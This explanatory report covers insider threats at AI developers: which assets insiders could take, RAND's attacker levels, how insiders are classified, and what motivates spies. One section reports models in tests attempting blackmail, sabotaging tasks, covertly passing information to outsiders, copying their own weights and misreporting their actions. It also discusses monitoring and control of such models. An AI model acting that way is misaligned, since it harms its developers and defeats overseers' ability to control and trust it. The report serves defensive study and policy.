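# Insider Threats at AI Developers: Types, Motives and Relative Risk

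## What is an insider threat, and what can an insider take from an AI developer?

An insider is a person who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems, information or people. Most insiders are employees, but the term also covers contractors, suppliers, repair staff and former employees. An insider threat is the possibility that one of them uses that access to harm the organisation, whether on purpose or not. Governments, banks and defence firms have long worried about this. AI developers now do too, because they hold a few things that rivals and foreign states want, including information that a person can memorise.

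Official definitions differ slightly on whether people who no longer have access count as insiders. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. The National Insider Threat Task Force's definition, given in the archived US guidance page *Insider Threat Mitigation*, covers only people who have access now, if read literally. The wider definition suits an AI developer better because a researcher who resigns loses her access but keeps what she learned.

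Insider risk is a looser term than insider threat. It means how likely insiders are to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, across the whole workforce rather than for one suspect. A company with no malicious staff still has insider risk, because someone will eventually mistype an email address and send a sensitive document to a competitor. Official use doesn't clearly separate the two terms (the Task Force defines insider threat as a kind of "risk"), and the difference matters little.

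CISA also looks well beyond information, counting espionage, sabotage, theft and workplace violence as insider threats. The agency revised its mitigation guide in September 2026, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material covers visitor screening, hostile departures and the use of AI to deceive people. At an AI developer, though, most of the concern is about information getting out.

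### Why authorised access changes the problem

An outsider who wants to steal a file from a company has to get into the network, get hold of a working account, widen that account's permissions, find the file, copy it, and get the copy out without anyone noticing. An engineer who works with the file every day already has the account and the permissions, so she can start at the copying step. She also knows which behaviour her colleagues would find odd. *Insider Threat*, a training text from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), attributes the "extraordinary damage" that insiders can do to their trusted status and authorised access.

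Many security controls check whether a person has permission to open a file. Insiders often do, so a developer relies on trust as much as on permissions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, defines unauthorised acquisition so that it includes an employee passing a technique to someone who has no right to see it, even if her own access was permitted.

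Not every insider can reach everything. In a well-run company, a recruiter has a badge and a laptop but no access to the models. Still, ordinary good security is not enough to protect against insiders. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) set out five levels of protection for AI developers after interviews with 32 experts. The second level amounts to following industry best practice everywhere. Its threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Protection against insiders begins only at the third level.

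### What an AI developer holds

Seven kinds of asset matter here. Developers seldom publish how many people can reach each one, so outside estimates are mostly guesswork. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers give regulators approximate counts of staff at each level of access. The counts would go in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of a company's insider defences would help a malicious insider.

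Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as very large files on the servers where the company trains the model, experiments on it and runs it for customers. Many employees use the weights indirectly, but few need to copy them, because most work can be done through a software interface that runs the model without giving the user the files. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts that number to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

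A thief who steals a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Those models are old now, but the gap between training and running costs explains much of why weights are worth stealing. The developer also can't see or stop what the thief does with the model.

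Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Some apply before or during training, such as a new model architecture or a better way to clean data. Others turn a raw trained model into a useful assistant, or make it cheaper to run. The same insight usually exists in code, in an internal document and in the heads of the people who worked it out. A small team can keep some insights to itself, but engineers across the company need to know many of the others to apply them.

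Someone who steals an algorithmic insight can use it in every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs roughly eight times the computing power to get the same result.

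Source code contains much of the same know-how in working form, along with a lot of routine supporting code. It is stored in shared repositories and on developers' own machines, and most technical staff need some of it, though seldom all. Stealing it saves a thief the engineering work needed to get a method that is known to work running reliably on thousands of chips.

Training datasets can be very large, and RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4's exceeded ten terabytes. The people who build and clean the datasets need access to them, as do some researchers. Much of the data is worth less to a thief than its size suggests, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and a rival could do the same. What the company made itself is more valuable, such as examples it paid specialists to write or its own recipe for filtering and mixing the rest.

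Credentials are passwords, access keys and login tokens, each a short string of characters. Everyone in the company has some, but a much smaller group of administrators has the ones that open the most sensitive systems. A credential has little value in itself, but it lets an outsider start with the insider's access. RAND lists exploiting exposed credentials as one way to reach the model weights.

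Business plans exist in documents, spreadsheets and conversations. Executives, finance staff and sales staff need them, and CISA's examples of insiders include people who know an organisation's prices, costs, weaknesses and future plans. A competitor who learns a launch date or next quarter's prices can launch its own product or change its own prices first.

An insider may have permission to use unreleased models, since developers use their newest models internally before the public sees them. Delaney and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of which was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. For GPT-4, the gap was about six months. Some staff also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Levels of access range from sending the model questions,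 to training it further, to reaching the weights. The first level is presumably the most widely held. Anyone with that level of access can use capabilities that nobody outside has yet, and can tell outsiders what is coming.

An insider can also do harm without stealing anything. They could sabotage the developer's own work, for instance by poisoning the data or tampering with the code that goes into the next model. They could also misuse a powerful internal model to help carry out a large cyberattack or develop a biological weapon.

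### A weight file against a conversation

Weights and insights are about as different as two secrets can be, and size is the easiest difference to see. Take a model with one trillion parameters, each parameter being one learned number, and store each number in two bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

A page of plain text has about 3,000 characters at one byte each, or 3 kilobytes. The weight file is the size of about 670 million such pages. Fifty thousand lines of source code, at forty characters a line, take up 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of the weight file.

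Two terabytes fits on a portable drive, but sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes nearly four and a half hours, which gives a company that monitors its network time to notice. RAND cites the size of frontier models as a reason copying or theft should be easier to monitor or prevent. A page of text takes a tiny fraction of a second to send over the same connection, and an insider may not need to send it over the network at all.

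A weight file is also a discrete object, so a company can, at least in principle, locate and secure every copy. A thief with the whole file needs only the model's architecture, or structural plan, and computers to run it on. RAND thinks an attacker might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

An insight has no such boundary, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give examples of one passing through a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Important insights can be compact. One example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Experts at the RAND workshop said that an insight of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some insights are big and awkward to steal, but the report finds no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it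 is to defend.

Whether it is worse to lose model weights or research insights depends a good deal on who steals them. Anyone with enough computers can use stolen weights immediately, but the weights are only one model, which better ones will replace. A stolen insight is of no use until someone builds with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the core techniques before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more usable.

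A thief needs chips, data and good engineers to use stolen methods. One who lacks these can still sell the methods or pass them to someone better equipped, but they may soon lose their value, since a rival might discover them independently within weeks. A criminal group would therefore usually get more from stolen weights, while a competing laboratory, or a state with its own large computing centres, might get more from the methods. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

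### RAND's scale of attackers

Besides access, an attacker's money, people, time and existing tools affect how dangerous they are. RAND combined these into a scale of five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse unchanged. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Typical actors | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
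| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months (insiders have far less) | Up to $1 million (insiders have far less) | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for insiders, significant access |
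| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

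The levels rate individual operations, not countries. Each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but reserves OC5 for the few operations it cares about most.

A disgruntled researcher has no team and almost no budget, so she would rank near the bottom of RAND's threat levels on resources alone. RAND places her in the third level, OC3, alongside crime syndicates, because of her access. Outsiders in the first three levels, by definition, start with no access to the organisation. RAND also groups insiders with syndicates because robust defence against each takes about the same investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

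The scale fits less well when an attacker has both kinds of strength. An employee working with a foreign intelligence service has her own access as well as the service's money and expertise. The teams RAND describes at OC4 and OC5 include specialists in human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic, in its February 2026 risk report, placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its security standard at the time and said that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

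## How are insiders classified?

Security teams sort insiders into types because different types call for different defences. RAND's scale puts all insiders at one level, alongside crime syndicates, which helps a company decide how much to spend on defence but not what to spend it on. Training and better default settings can reduce careless mistakes, but they do little to stop a researcher who wants to sell a training method, because she already knows the rules and intends to break them.

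There is no agreed list of insider types. A committee of the US Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA, 2015) that tried to improve the definition of insider threat noted that many definitions already existed and that most left out part of the problem. One cause of the confusion is that some schemes sort insiders by what they did, others by what they intended, and others by their position in the company. Several use all three criteria.

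### The main schemes

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has studied insider incidents since 2001, and specialists usually call its work by the name of its security group, CERT. In the seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) define insider threat as the potential for someone who "has or had authorized access" to critical assets to use it in a way that could harm the organisation, whether maliciously or unintentionally. They divide incidents into seven kinds:

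- theft of intellectual property
- sabotage of information technology
- fraud
- misuse of authorised access
- unintentional incidents
- national security espionage
- workplace violence

This is mostly a list of acts. At an AI lab, an employee who copies source code commits intellectual property theft, and one who corrupts a training run commits sabotage. But "unintentional incidents" describes a state of mind, and espionage depends partly on who receives the information. Copying a weight file could count as intellectual property theft if the file went to a start-up and as espionage if it went to a foreign government.

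CISA classifies insider threats first by intent. Unintentional threats come from negligence, where someone knows the policy and ignores it, or from accidents, such as a mistyped email address. Intentional threats are actions meant to harm the organisation for personal benefit or because of a personal grievance. CISA's "other threats" category covers collusive threats, in which insiders work with an outsider, and third-party threats, which come from contractors and vendors.

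These categories overlap. A contractor who takes a bribe from a criminal gang is an intentional threat, a collusive threat and a third-party threat, so anyone counting incidents has to decide which label takes priority. CISA's "indirect" third-party threats are generally flaws in systems rather than people.

The National Insider Threat Task Force, which helps US agencies protect classified information, uses a simpler division. Its fact sheet describes an insider threat as coming from someone who misuses or betrays authorised access to a government resource "wittingly or unwittingly". The damage can come through espionage, terrorism, sabotage, unauthorised disclosure, or the loss or degradation of an agency's resources. DISA's *Mission Assurance for Senior Leaders* also contrasts malicious insiders with unwitting ones and has no separate type for careless people. "Unwitting" in this sense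 covers both an employee who loses a laptop and an employee whom a spy has tricked, although the two cases need different protection.

Companies have made much more detailed classifications. Intel's *A Field Guide to Insider Threat* (2015) has a matrix, a list of event types and profiles of the people who might cause them. The event types include accidental leaks, misuse, fraud, physical theft and violence, according to a summary by 404 Tech Support. According to an RSA Conference session on the guide, there are 60 separate "threat vectors", or ways an insider can do harm. A list that long helps a security team check for gaps in its defences, but it is less useful for comparing companies, since most of the 60 categories would be empty in any given year.

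Security vendors tend to use shorter lists. Akamai's *What Is an Insider Threat?* has three types: malicious insiders, negligent insiders and "compromised insiders", whose accounts an outsider has hijacked.

### Three questions that sort most cases

Most of the differences between these schemes come down to three questions about the person involved.

- Did they know that their action would harm the company, or that someone would gain at its expense?
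- Did they choose freely?
- For whom did they act?

The question about knowledge is whether the insider knowingly caused harm, not whether they knowingly broke a rule. If an engineer uses a personal laptop knowing that company policy forbids it, but expects nothing bad to happen, the answer is no.

A malicious insider is someone who knew what they were doing and chose it freely. "Malicious" is harsher than it needs to be, because it includes someone who likes their employer and only wants to bring something useful to their next job. Someone who knew what they were doing but acted because of a threat to themselves or others is a coerced insider.

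The classification of insiders who didn't know they were causing harm depends on whether an adversary arranged the mistake, not on free choice. An employee whom an adversary tricked into helping is an unwitting insider, even if she thought she was acting for her own company. An employee who caused harm through carelessness, without being deceived, is a negligent insider. Most of CISA's accidents also belong in this second group, since typing an address without checking it is a small act of carelessness.

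Malicious insiders can also be classified by whom they act for. Some steal for themselves, others for a competitor or a foreign state. This is separate from who initiated the theft. A researcher who decides on her own to steal a file, and only then offers it to a foreign government, is a self-initiated insider, even though a state benefits. An employee who copied the same file after an outsider approached him would be a recruited insider.

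How freely an insider acts is a matter of degree. A threat to imprison someone's brother is clearly coercion, but a recruiter who mentions an employee's debts may be making an offer, a threat or both. People can also move from one type to another. An employee who willingly sells a document is a malicious insider, but he becomes a coerced one if he supplies more because the buyer threatens to expose him. It is therefore better to classify each act than to give each person a single label.

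The table shows where each type fits best in the schemes above. A compromised account has its own column because the person using the access is an outsider.

| Scheme | Malicious | Negligent | Coerced | Unwitting | Compromised account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT, in Gardner and colleagues | Theft, sabotage, fraud, espionage, violence, most misuse | Unintentional incident | No type of its own; sorted by the act | Unintentional incident | No type of its own |
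| CISA | Intentional, sometimes also collusive | Negligence or accident | No clear place | Accident | No type of its own |
| National Insider Threat Task Force | Witting | Unwitting | Witting | Unwitting | No type of its own |
| Intel, by event type | Fraud, physical theft, violence, some misuse | Accidental leak | Depends on the event | Depends on the event | Depends on the event |
| Akamai | Malicious | Negligent | Malicious, if it fits at all | Negligent | Compromised insider |

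The coerced column is the weakest because none of the official schemes gives coerced people a type of their own, although some practitioners recognise them. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, describes insiders as potentially "compromised, coerced, or completely unaware that they are helping an attacker". Leaving coercion out matters in practice because a company that treats a threatened employee as a thief gives her a good reason to hide the threat, when an early report could have stopped the loss.

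### Five invented cases at an AI lab

A researcher downloads the code for an unreleased training method and sells it to a competing lab. She does this knowingly, without coercion, and for the money. She is a malicious insider under every scheme, and CERT would classify the incident as theft of intellectual property.

A data engineer shares a folder of internal documents through a public link because setting the permissions properly would take twenty minutes, and a stranger finds the link. The engineer closely fits CISA's description of a negligent insider, someone who knows the policy and ignores it. The Task Force would call him unwitting, even though he knew the rule.

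A systems administrator who hands over an access key because foreign officials threaten to send her brother to prison is a coerced insider. She counts as witting under the Task Force's classification because she acted knowingly, and CERT would probably call her act espionage. CISA's definition of an intentional threat fits her poorly because she wanted neither personal benefit nor revenge.

Schemes differ more over cases in which an outsider tricks an employee. Suppose a man claiming to work in the IT department calls a recruiter, persuades her to read out a login code, and uses her account to copy the company's hiring plans. She is an unwitting insider, and he is an outsider using a compromised account. CISA's closest example is an employee who unknowingly clicks on a link in a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into helping an attacker), which it classifies as an accident.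 INSA's *Categories of Insider Threats* also treats phishing scams as unintentional. Akamai counts falling for a phishing attack as negligence but calls a person with a hijacked account a compromised insider. An analyst using Akamai's list could put the recruiter in either category, depending on whether he looks at the phone call or the copying.

The hardest case to classify is an engineer who copies source code to his own laptop, against company policy, to finish some work at home over a weekend. Eight months later he joins a rival, finds the files still on the laptop and uses them. Based on the three questions, he was negligent when he copied the code and malicious when he used it. The classification is much the same under CISA's categories.

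An older CERT definition, quoted in SANS Institute's *Decoding Insider Threat*, calls an insider malicious if he intentionally exceeded or misused his access in a way that damaged the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's information. That definition requires no wish to harm anyone. The engineer intentionally took the files out of the company's control, so he could arguably count as malicious from the first weekend. By contrast, the Task Force's wording, read literally, would not cover him even when he uses the code, because by then he no longer has any access to misuse.

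A real investigator would also struggle to establish the engineer's intentions. The company would probably discover the copying only after he had left, and the logs can look identical whether an employee was innocently working over the weekend or carrying out a planned theft.

### Where the schemes disagree, and what it does to the numbers

Some counts of insider incidents depend most on whether they include compromised accounts. Security teams have a good practical reason to include them, because they can't tell from a strange login who is using the account. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* groups careless staff, stolen credentials and AI agents together as cases of trusted access used in unintended ways. This grouping makes sense for designing alarms but much less sense for estimating how often employees betray their employer, because an employee whose password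 leaked from an unrelated website hasn't betrayed anyone.

Former staff are easier to classify. CERT and CISA both count them as insiders. The National Insider Threat Task Force words its definition more narrowly, but still uses former staff as examples in its advice to organisations. In one example, a retired scientist recruited former colleagues to steal trade secrets. In another, a disgruntled employee left with his employer's secrets, and the foreign company that paid for them hired him as a "consultant".

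US agencies that handle classified material count contractors as employees, because the national policy's definition of "employee" includes contract personnel, according to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024). Private companies vary more. SANS Institute's *What Is Your Definition of Insider Threat* leaves each organisation to decide whether to include outside vendors, because many companies have a separate team for third-party risk. If a contractor who labels training data leaks some of it, a company with such a team may record the leak as a third-party incident and leave it out of its insider count.

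Whether whistleblowers are classified as insider threats depends on values as well as definitions. The US national policy of 2012 lists unauthorised disclosure of national security information as a form of insider damage, alongside espionage and terrorism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* criticises this grouping for combining very different acts, and warns that the government can now use its spy-hunters and counterterrorism specialists against leakers. The Task Force's 2024 guide includes whistleblower-protection officials in the working group that designs an agency's programme, which is a useful safeguard but doesn't settle whether whistleblowers count as insider threats.

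CISA's page supports two different answers to whether an employee who reports a dangerous model out of principle is an insider threat. It lists unauthorised disclosure among the harmful behaviours, but it ties intentional threats to personal benefit or grievance, and she may have neither motive. A better test is whether she misused her access. A legally permitted report to a regulator isn't misuse, so a lab shouldn't count her as an insider threat for making one. If she also publishes unrelated source code, that is misuse, however good her reasons for the report were. Many real disclosures would fall between these two cases, so a lab that counts them at all should count them separately.

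All these choices can change the figures a lot. Suppose that an AI lab records 20 incidents in a year:

- 10 in which current employees mishandle data through carelessness
- 5 in which outsiders use stolen credentials
- 2 in which current employees steal files
- 1 in which a contractor steals files
- 1 in which a former employee uses files he took with him
- 1 in which a current employee gives internal documents to a journalist without permission

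The number and share of malicious incidents at the lab depend on the classification scheme. A broad scheme counts all 20 incidents, of which five, or a quarter, are malicious if the journalist's source is treated as malicious. Excluding the compromised accounts leaves 15 incidents and raises the malicious share to a third. A narrow scheme that also excludes the contractor, the former employee and the leak to the journalist leaves 12 incidents, of which two, or a sixth, are malicious.

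The way researchers collect cases also affects how common each type appears to be. CERT's collection contains more than 3,000 incidents, and Gardner and colleagues include only those in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. These cases are reliable because a court has tested the evidence, but they exclude thieves who were never caught and employees whose company dismissed them quietly to avoid publicity. Careless and deceived employees seldom end up in court, so they are probably underrepresented. Published surveys of how common each type is have the same problem, and they also define the types differently.

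### Should a misaligned AI model count as an insider?

All the schemes so far assume that an insider is human. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) recommend that the US government also treat AI models in sensitive settings as possible insiders. Their policy memo, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, focuses on misaligned models, whose goals and behaviour depart from what their developers or users intended.

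The case for classifying AI models as insiders rests on the official definitions, which require only authorised access and actions that can cause damage, whether intended or not. Models increasingly have that access. The US Department of War runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. Researchers have also recorded models attempting potentially damaging actions in tests, including blackmail, sabotaging tasks, covertly reporting information to outsiders and copying their own weights elsewhere. Some also tried to reach restricted tools or gave false accounts of what they had done.

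Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in a test designed to provoke it may not carry over to real use, though they say a few anomalies have already occurred outside tests. Models can also leak information by mistake, without being misaligned.

The memo also points out that several US policies define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that follow them may not cover AI models. It suggests that models could even pose a higher risk than employees, because employees are vetted and monitored while models may not be. CISA's 2026 guide doesn't fill this gap, because, as SecureWorld points out, its new material on AI doesn't treat AI systems themselves as a source of insider risk. FedScoop cites a US defence agency bulletin in which 44% of surveyed organisations had little or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing.

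The memo is about government, but its reasoning applies at least as well to AI developers, because a model that writes code inside a company may be able to read the repositories that contain the company's algorithmic insights.

The main objection is that motive and deterrence don't carry over from people to software. Much of managing human insiders involves noticing debts, grievances or suspicious contacts, and making sure staff know that they can lose their jobs and go to prison for theft. A model has no salary to lose and no fear of a criminal record. Even the three questions are hard to apply to a model, because researchers dispute whether it can know what it is doing in the relevant sense, and it isn't clear what it would mean for it to choose freely. SecureWorld quotes Morey Haber, an adviser at the security company BeyondTrust, who points out that an AI agent with broad permissions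 can exceed its intended scope without any human intending it.

This objection weakens the claim by Pistillo and colleagues that the two risks are "functionally indistinguishable", but not their practical advice. Official definitions of insiders already include people who cause harm by accident, who have no motive either. The memo recommends three measures for models: adversarial testing, continuous monitoring, and controls that limit the damage if the other two fail. None of these depends on the model fearing punishment. Testing may work better on models than on people, since a company can put the same model through a thousand invented temptations before giving it access, and can't do that to a new employee.

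The insider analogy therefore helps in deciding what a model should have access to, but it is a poor guide to why a model might misbehave or what would deter it. It is better to count incidents caused by AI models separately and keep the word "insider" for people, because a lab running ten thousand copies of one faulty agent could otherwise quickly log far more insider incidents than its staff would cause.

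## Why do insiders act against their employers?

An insider's motive affects what they take and who ends up with it. An engineer who wants a better job will copy whatever a new employer could use, while one who wants revenge may prefer to break something. Motive also affects which defences work. A promotion might stop the first engineer from stealing, but it would do little to dissuade someone who thinks the company is endangering the world. Negligent and unwitting insiders mean no harm, so the question of motive applies only to malicious and coerced ones. Much of the evidence is about people who spied on governments, because governments have caught and studied spies for decades.

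### The four motives in MICE

Intelligence officers often sum up the reasons for spying as MICE: money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a Soviet KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

Aldrich Ames is the usual example of an insider motivated by money. He was a CIA officer with debts who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered secrets for $50,000. He eventually earned about $2.7 million from spying, according to *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal. His salary was less than $70,000, but he paid more than half a million dollars in cash for a house, which helped expose him.

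Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years out of ideology and took no salary for it. At her sentencing, she said she had felt morally obliged to help Cuba defend itself against US policy (Herbig, 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*).

John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow in the 1950s, is a well-known case of coercion. The KGB photographed him having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain, and threatened to expose him. He passed naval secrets to the Soviets, who also paid him, until his arrest in 1962. Burkett thinks coerced people seldom make good spies, because they resent the person controlling them and do just enough to avoid punishment. *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, from the UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), gives examples of criminal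 and terrorist groups also coercing employees.

Payne and Mienie (2023) illustrate ego with Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent whose high opinion of himself led him to despise the FBI and pass its secrets to Moscow. Burkett treats the desire for revenge as part of ego, but Payne and Mienie add a separate letter, G, for grievance. Their example of grievance is Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain after missing a promotion he thought he deserved.

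Burkett, however, uses Penkovsky as an example of ideology. Experts also disagree about Hanssen. Herbig mentions the thrill he got from beating the system, and she cites a psychiatrist who interviewed him and two other spies who wanted money. The psychiatrist concluded that the deeper motive in such cases was usually a fear of failure. Specialists can't agree on what drove these two famous spies, so a company's security team is unlikely to be more certain about the motives of an engineer it has just caught.

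### What MICE leaves out

The common criticism of MICE is that it attributes a complicated decision to a single cause. Ames later said that he spied for the money, but because it meant he was "not a failure" rather than for what it could buy, so his motive could be classed as money or ego. *Treason 101*, a US government training text, warns that many people who spy for money have emotional needs more pressing than their financial ones. Irvin goes further and argues that the standard categories are outlets for a private motive that comes from the spy's sense of self, rather than motives themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't help a company much, because employers can see debts and missed promotions more easily than someone's sense of self.

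Burkett's main complaint is that MICE lists weaknesses that might make someone willing to spy but doesn't explain much about how a willing person becomes a long-term spy. Ames, for example, intended to make a single sale. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who met him, told him that the KGB's only concern was his safety, and that it could protect him better if it knew who might inform on him. Cherkashin didn't threaten him or offer him more money, but Ames then wrote down the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union. Ames went to the embassy for money, but money doesn't fully explain why he named so many sources.

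Burkett's alternative is RASCLS, which he takes from six principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini in 1984:

- Reciprocation: people feel they should return a favour, even a small one they didn't ask for.
- Authority: people tend to go along with someone who seems important or has a powerful organisation behind them.
- Scarcity: an offer looks more valuable when it may soon disappear.
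- Commitment and consistency: once people have agreed to something small, they want their later behaviour to match.
- Liking: people trust those who seem similar to them and who take an interest in them.
- Social proof: people who are unsure what to do copy what others have done.

Herbig describes the case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who was thinking about retiring into a well-paid consulting job. Bergersen met Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who was secretly collecting information for a Chinese official. Kuo befriended him, paid for meals and trips to Las Vegas, and talked of making him a partner in a new defence consulting firm. Kuo first asked for unrestricted reports, and later for classified ones. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan.

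Under MICE this is a money case, and Herbig also codes money as the insider's main motive. RASCLS highlights the friendship, favours and small first requests that came before the serious crime. These early steps matter to an employer because, at that stage, an employee can still report a new friend's odd requests without confessing to serious wrongdoing.

RASCLS also has weaknesses. Cialdini's evidence comes from ordinary persuasion, such as a Boy Scout getting him to buy two chocolate bars he didn't want, which is very different from persuading someone to risk life in prison. Herbig similarly notes that a favour automatically produces only some helpful response, such as a harmless favour in return. Burkett fits the six principles to spies whose stories he already knows, which is much easier than predicting who will agree to spy. Because RASCLS is about one person influencing another, it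 can't explain why self-initiated insiders decide to act before anyone has approached them.

### How motives changed among American spies

Herbig's study, the fourth in a series from the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre (PERSEREC), covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences after 1947. Herbig divided them into three groups by the date their offences began. Coders used press reports, court papers and other public sources to identify each person's motives and determine the main one.

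For each motive in the table, the first figure is the share of people for whom it was the only or main motive. The figure in brackets, calculated from Herbig's counts, is the share who had that motive at all. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, so it includes ideology. "Ingratiation" means trying to please someone, such as a lover, a relative or the spy's contact.

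| Motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% (60%) | 63% (78%) | 37% (55%) |
| Divided loyalties | 22% (25%) | 18% (24%) | 35% (45%) |
| Disgruntlement | 17% (25%) | 7% (30%) | 15% (30%) |
| Ingratiation | 7% (9%) | 9% (16%) | 10% (33%) |
| Coercion | 7% (10%) | 0% (3%) | 0% (3%) |
| Thrills | 1% (15%) | 1% (14%) | 0% (7%) |
| Recognition or ego | 0% (3%) | 1% (9%) | 1% (27%) |

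Money was the most common motive in every period, but its lead almost disappeared after 1990. It motivated 37 of the 67 people in the latest group, or 55%. The 28% given in the study's summary is too low because it is money's share of the 134 motives the coders recorded for that group, not the share of people. People in the latest group had two motives each on average, compared with about one and a half in the earliest.

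Recognition became a more common motive, which is the change most relevant to companies. Herbig uses the word for wanting rewards for one's talents, such as a better job or the chance to advise someone powerful. More than a quarter of offenders after 1990 had this motive, including Bergersen, who hoped for a partnership, but it was hardly ever the main one.

Herbig thinks coercion became rarer because the Soviet Union lost its hold over Eastern Europe, where it could threaten the relatives of people living in the West, and because growing acceptance of homosexuality made blackmail of the kind Vassall faced less effective. Neither change rules out new forms of coercion, and a state can still threaten an employee's relatives who live there.

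Some of the shift towards divided loyalties may come from how PERSEREC chose its cases. Traditional espionage, in which someone passes controlled national security information to a foreign government, made up 95% of cases in the 1980s group but only 78% of the latest one. The rest included leaks, illegal exports and thefts of trade secrets. The totals are also small enough for a few cases to change which motive ranks first. Of the 37 people in PERSEREC's previous edition, published in 2008, who had spied since 1990, 17 did so mainly out of ideology or allegiance and 10 mainly for money, according to The Washington Times (2008). By 2017 ideology or allegiance no longer led, with 24 cases out of 67 compared with 25 for money.

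Payment is also a poor guide to motive. Of the latest group, 68% received nothing, but across all three periods, only about a quarter of the unpaid spies acted out of ideology or loyalty and sought no payment. About half got caught before they could hand anything over.

### How many insiders start on their own?

British research on insiders is broader than Herbig's, which covers only espionage. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* describes the 2013 Insider Data Collection Study, which drew on cases from the UK and overseas. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which replaced CPNI, reports that 76% of the study's cases were self-initiated and 6% involved deliberate infiltration, in which a placed agent took the job in order to misuse it. The other 18% presumably includes employees whom outsiders recruited after they had joined. CPNI (2021) reports that insiders commonly have several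 motives, and that financial gain is the most common primary one.

American figures also show more self-initiated insiders than recruited ones, though by different margins. In Herbig's latest group, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Family or friends brought in two-fifths of those recruits, so foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter of the whole group. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders recruited or induced 14% of the roughly 1,100 malicious insiders in CERT's collection. Competitors recruited or induced only 29 people.

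All these studies count only insiders who were discovered, and some are narrower. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a later PERSEREC study, includes only people who were arrested. This probably overstates the share of self-initiated insiders, because an untrained person who contacts a foreign embassy on impulse is easier to catch than someone with a professional intelligence service helping them avoid attention. The true shares of recruited employees and placed agents are therefore likely to be higher than the published ones, though nobody can say by how much.

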